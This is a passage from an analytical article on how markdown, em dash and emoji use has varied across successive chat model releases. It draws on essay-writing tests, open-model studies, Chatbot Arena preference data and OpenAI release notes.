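The same instructions also allow negative weights for pitfalls, but each pitfall must describe the answer as failing to mention something or recommending something wrong. "Uses headers for a two-sentence reply" doesn't fit that template, so a developer who wanted to discourage needless markup this way would have to change the template. Reflection AI targeted unnecessary markdown more directly, with filters and reward changes.

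Rubrics can also encourage formatting. *Dr. Bench* (2025), which evaluates long research reports, awards a point for presenting key points in ordered or unordered lists. That may be reasonable for a report of many pages, and the rubric is meant for evaluation, but if it were used as a training reward, it would reward lists directly.

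## Have successive chat models become more heavily formatted?

Newer chat models don't consistently use more formatting than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used plenty of markdown in a set of test essays, but the newer GPT-5.4 used none. Over roughly the same period, Alibaba's Qwen vision models went from plain paragraphs to bulleted documents with bold labels. OpenAI has also changed how much markdown and emoji ChatGPT uses, at one point raising and then lowering emoji use within two months.

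The available measurements differ in prompts and in what they count, so they can't be joined into one curve.

| Models | Prompts | Access | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 | Ten 1,000-word essays | OpenAI's developer interface (API), no system prompt | Markdown elements per 1,000 words | 5.4, 6.3 and 0 |
| Four generations of Qwen vision models | Questions that test alignment with the Chinese state | Open models | Share of answers laid out as structured documents | Under 2% for the older two, about 63% for the newer two |
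| Fifteen open models from five families, 2024 to 2026 | 279 open-ended questions | Open models | How often two models differ in whether they use a list | Down 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 805 AlpacaEval questions | Open model | Share of answers with bold, and with lists | 54% and 68% |

The Llama 3 8B figures are for the released chat model that Zhang and colleagues started from. None of these measurements covers the original GPT-4, the GPT-6 line or Llama 4, and none includes emoji.

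### Twelve models write essays

The OpenAI figures come from *The Last Fingerprint*, whose author asked twelve models to write essays on ten everyday topics in February and March 2026. Each model also wrote a second set with instructions to use flowing prose without markdown. The author counted headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text together, and separately counted em dashes, the long dashes that many readers treat as a sign of AI writing.

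| Model | First release | Markdown elements per 1,000 words | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | November 2024 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
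| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |

OpenAI's models show the clearest change, dropping from about six markdown elements per 1,000 words to none. However, an essay with section headings usually has several, so ten essays amount to roughly ten independent observations, despite containing thousands of words. If a quarter of GPT-5.4's essays contained markdown, a set of ten would still have none about 6% of the time. Heavy use in essays is therefore very unlikely, but occasional use is still possible.

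The comparisons within other companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are its small, medium and large models, so the newest Claude in the table is also the largest. The two Llama models also differ greatly in size, and the two Gemini models belong to the same generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three essays per condition because of limits on API use.

Claude Opus 4.6 and both Gemini models used about one formatting element per 1,000 words, which could be a single title above each essay. GPT-4.1's rate would fit a title and about five section headings. The count combines headings, bold text and bullets, so it can't confirm either explanation.

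The main experiment found 1.91 elements per 1,000 words for Llama 3.1 8B's chat version, but a separate test of a compressed copy on a local machine found only 0.54 (five elements in 9,241 words). A gap of one or two elements per 1,000 words between models may therefore mean little, though the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 is much larger.

Essays are also an unusual test because people expect them to be in prose. GPT-5.4 may have become better at recognizing when prose is appropriate while still using many bullets elsewhere. Requests for advice or instructions would be a better test. In May 2026, OpenAI was still trying to reduce "bullet-heavy responses" in a sibling model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

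### Are em dashes left over from markdown?

The instruction to write prose removed almost all markdown, but its effect on em dashes varied much more across models. GPT-4.1 kept 86% of its em dashes, DeepSeek V3 kept 78%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept none.

*The Last Fingerprint* proposes that em dashes are a remnant of markdown. Models train on web text in which hyphens open list items and rows of hyphens separate sections, so they may learn to mark boundaries with dashes. Training from human feedback would then strengthen or weaken this tendency. An instruction to avoid markdown would remove headers and bullets but leave em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation.

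This is a hypothesis, and the persistence of em dashes does little to support it. The instruction listed headers, bullet points, bold text and lists but not em dashes, so a model would keep using em dashes even if they had nothing to do with markdown.

The author therefore tested four models with an added instruction not to use em dashes. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 8.20 per 1,000 words under the ordinary markdown ban to 3.86, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 4.75 to 1.57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them completely. In longer essays, which averaged about 3,100 words, GPT-4.1 still used 6.97 per 1,000 words despite the added instruction. GPT-4.1 evidently has difficulty avoiding em dashes, but that doesn't show where the tendency came from.

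The large drop in Claude's em dashes is better evidence of a link between em dashes and markdown, since nobody had asked Claude to remove them, but the request for "flowing prose" may have changed its punctuation for reasons unrelated to markdown. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between markdown use and em dash use is about 0.59, so the two tend to occur together. But models from one company share training methods, so these aren't twelve independent cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 also use many em dashes but little markdown.

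The author compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training, the only direct test of how that training changed the model's formatting. The base model produced 28 markdown elements in 8,186 words, and the chat version produced the five mentioned above, a reduction of about 84% per word. Post-training also removed the base model's roughly four em dashes.

This result supports the idea that base models already tend to use markdown. It counts against the idea that human feedback generally amplifies that tendency, at least for essays. However, the comparison is small, and a base model may respond to an essay request by writing something like a web page, headings included. The comparison also covers all of post-training, which the author calls "RLHF" for short, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference optimization.

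The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, as the author acknowledges, because training could have amplified em dash use in models that use many and suppressed it in models that use none. A stronger test would use models pretrained mostly on books or speech transcripts, which contain little markdown. If those models used em dashes just as often, markdown would be an unlikely source.

Models may instead have learned em dashes from nineteenth-century books, which used them heavily, or raters may associate them with educated writing. Human use also varies widely, from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words across eight published essays, with an average of 3.23, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range.

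### Open models

The largest measured increase is in Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrote flat paragraphs in more than 98% of trials. The later Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3.5 9B wrote structured documents with bullets, bold section labels, horizontal rules and a closing summary in about 63% of trials. Because the difference was so large, the researchers removed the markup and other structural elements before comparing answer lengths.

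The four models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the change. The prompts may explain part of it because, as the title indicates, newer models tended to reframe sensitive questions that older ones refused. A refusal is usually short and rarely needs bullets, so formatting could become more common because the newer models answered more questions. Repeating the count on everyday questions would show how much of the increase remains.

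Qiu and colleagues covered more families by taking one model per year from Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. As in their comparison of training stages, they measured distances between answers, which can show convergence but not its direction. Suppose one model uses a list in a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt and another does so in a share $q$. The chance that two of their answers differ in whether they have a list is

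$$d = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If one model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the other in 50%, $d$ is 0.5. If the second model's share rises to 90%, $d$ falls to 0.18, but it is also 0.18 if both models use lists in 10% of their answers. The researchers found that the average distance for lists fell by 39.8% between 2024 and 2026, which could mean that all the families now use lists often or that they all use them rarely.

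Models from different families became more alike in their use of lists, with the distance between them in list density falling by 21.1%. List density also reflects how many items the answers contain. The distance for headers rose by 8%, but the uncertainty range included zero, so there was no clear change.

A different figure from the same study gives a rough idea of how common formatting is in recent models. The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of answers from all prompts and all 18 of their models. If a share $P$ of all answers has some feature, two independently drawn answers differ in that feature with probability

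$$d_{\text{random}} = 2P(1-P)$$

The measured value for headers was 0.507. The formula has a maximum of 0.5, so the small excess is probably sampling noise, and about half of all answers must have had a header. The value for lists was 0.368, which implies that either 76% or 24% of answers had one. The value for bold or italic text was 0.327, which implies either 79% or 21%.

The higher figures are more plausible, because if only 24% of answers had lists, more than half of the answers with headers would have had no list. The same reasoning applies to bold and italics.

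These levels are high for prompts that included requests for a joke, a poem about a man and an email subject line. But the estimate pools models from 2024 to 2026, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones used more headers than the older ones. Counting the headers in the underlying answers year by year could settle this.

### Style changes in ChatGPT

Some changes between releases are decisions about style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes several changes to how ChatGPT writes, and the next table adds one reported in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).

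| Date | Model | Change, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | GPT-4o | More emoji, perhaps especially when the user writes with them |
| March 27, 2025 | GPT-4o | Fewer emoji and fewer levels of markdown |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | No unnecessary formatting or emoji |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

GPT-4o's use of emoji rose and fell within 57 days, while the model's name stayed the same. A count labelled "GPT-4o" therefore depends on when the researcher collected the answers and which version they used. Developers could use the March update immediately as the latest ChatGPT version, while a dated version with the same improvements was due some weeks later.

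OpenAI doesn't explain how it produced these changes. It's unclear whether the company set out to add emoji in January 2025 or noticed the increase after training for something else. The March description draws on feedback from early testers, and neither the January nor the March entry gives counts. The two changes to GPT-5.5 Instant came 23 days apart. The second suggests that some answers still had too many bullets after the launch version had supposedly cut unnecessary formatting.

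Formatting may also have changed without any announcement. In August 2024, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed and was still working out how to measure such differences in detail. Training on user feedback could have added markdown without anyone intending it, but confirming this would require comparing the amount of markdown in answers from before and after the update.

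OpenAI's cuts went against what voters tend to reward. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked an AI model to pick which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then compared its picks with people's votes. They call their measure strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{p - 0.5}{0.5} \times \text{relevance}$$

Here relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait, and $p$ is how often the voter chose that answer. Structured formatting had the highest strength of all the traits in general Chatbot Arena data, at 0.17. If every pair differed in formatting, the more structured answer would have won 58.5% of the time. This is a correlation, so it also reflects any other advantages structured answers have.

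### Emoji on the Arena

There is less evidence about emoji in other companies' models. In a later version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues show how several models explained the abbreviation HTTP. GPT-5.5 gave a very short answer, while the Claude and Mistral models used more bold text and emoji. These answers illustrate a difference between models, but they come from a single prompt and can't establish a trend.

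Critics faulted an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick for giving long, emoji-heavy answers on Chatbot Arena. Meta submitted this chat-tuned variant in April 2025 but released a different version to the public, so the variant's emoji are a poor guide to how the public version writes. Anyone using Arena answers to track Llama's style would have to treat the variant as a separate model, or emoji would appear to surge in one release and disappear in the next.

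### Why a series of releases isn't a training curve

A change in formatting between successive releases could come from differences in pretraining data, example conversations, preference data, reward model or system prompt. Checkpoints from one training run, by contrast, share the same pretrained model, and researchers can test them with identical prompts and settings.

Comparing only a base model and its finished chat version can hide changes in formatting during training. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B used less markdown in essays than the base model did. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 8B from the same base model, and its formatting rose by 24 percentage points at the DPO stage. These results are compatible because Meta's SFT may have removed a lot of markdown and its preference training may then have restored some of it. A comparison of the base and final models would show only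 the overall decrease.

Deliberate corrections can hide growth in the same way. Suppose preference optimization adds 20 percentage points to the share of formatted answers in every training run, and the developer then chooses plainer example conversations so that the next model starts 20 points below where the last one finished. The finished models would all have the same level of formatting, even though it rose during every run. Formatting can also increase from one finished model to the next without growing during preference optimization, if the new example conversations come from a heavily formatted model.

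The models compared differ in more than their release year. Qiu and colleagues tried to match sizes, but their Qwen models had 14 billion parameters in 2024 and 2025 and 9 billion in 2026. The newest OLMo model has a different architecture, and its developers had released only the DPO version. Qiu and colleagues also turned off reasoning in models that can answer with or without it. They call the trends descriptive and don't attribute them to any single cause.

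Changes to the product around a model can also affect how much formatting users see. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality through its system prompt. Users can also choose a base style and adjust emoji use in ChatGPT's settings, so two people could see very different amounts of formatting from the same model on the same day.

Researchers can't always go back and check how earlier ChatGPT models formatted their answers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. It kept GPT-4o available through the API at the time, but the API doesn't apply ChatGPT's own instructions and settings. A history of formatting in ChatGPT itself would need answers saved while each version was in use, along with their dates and settings.

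User complaints can't fill this gap, because people's standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between models that had not changed. Voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

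In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among repeat voters, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole increase. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters still agreed about which answer was better.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure formatting, but bullets and emoji could also annoy people more as they become familiar, even if a model uses no more of them than before. A rise in complaints could then be mistaken for a rise in use. Counting formatting elements in saved answers avoids this problem because the counting rule stays the same from year to year.
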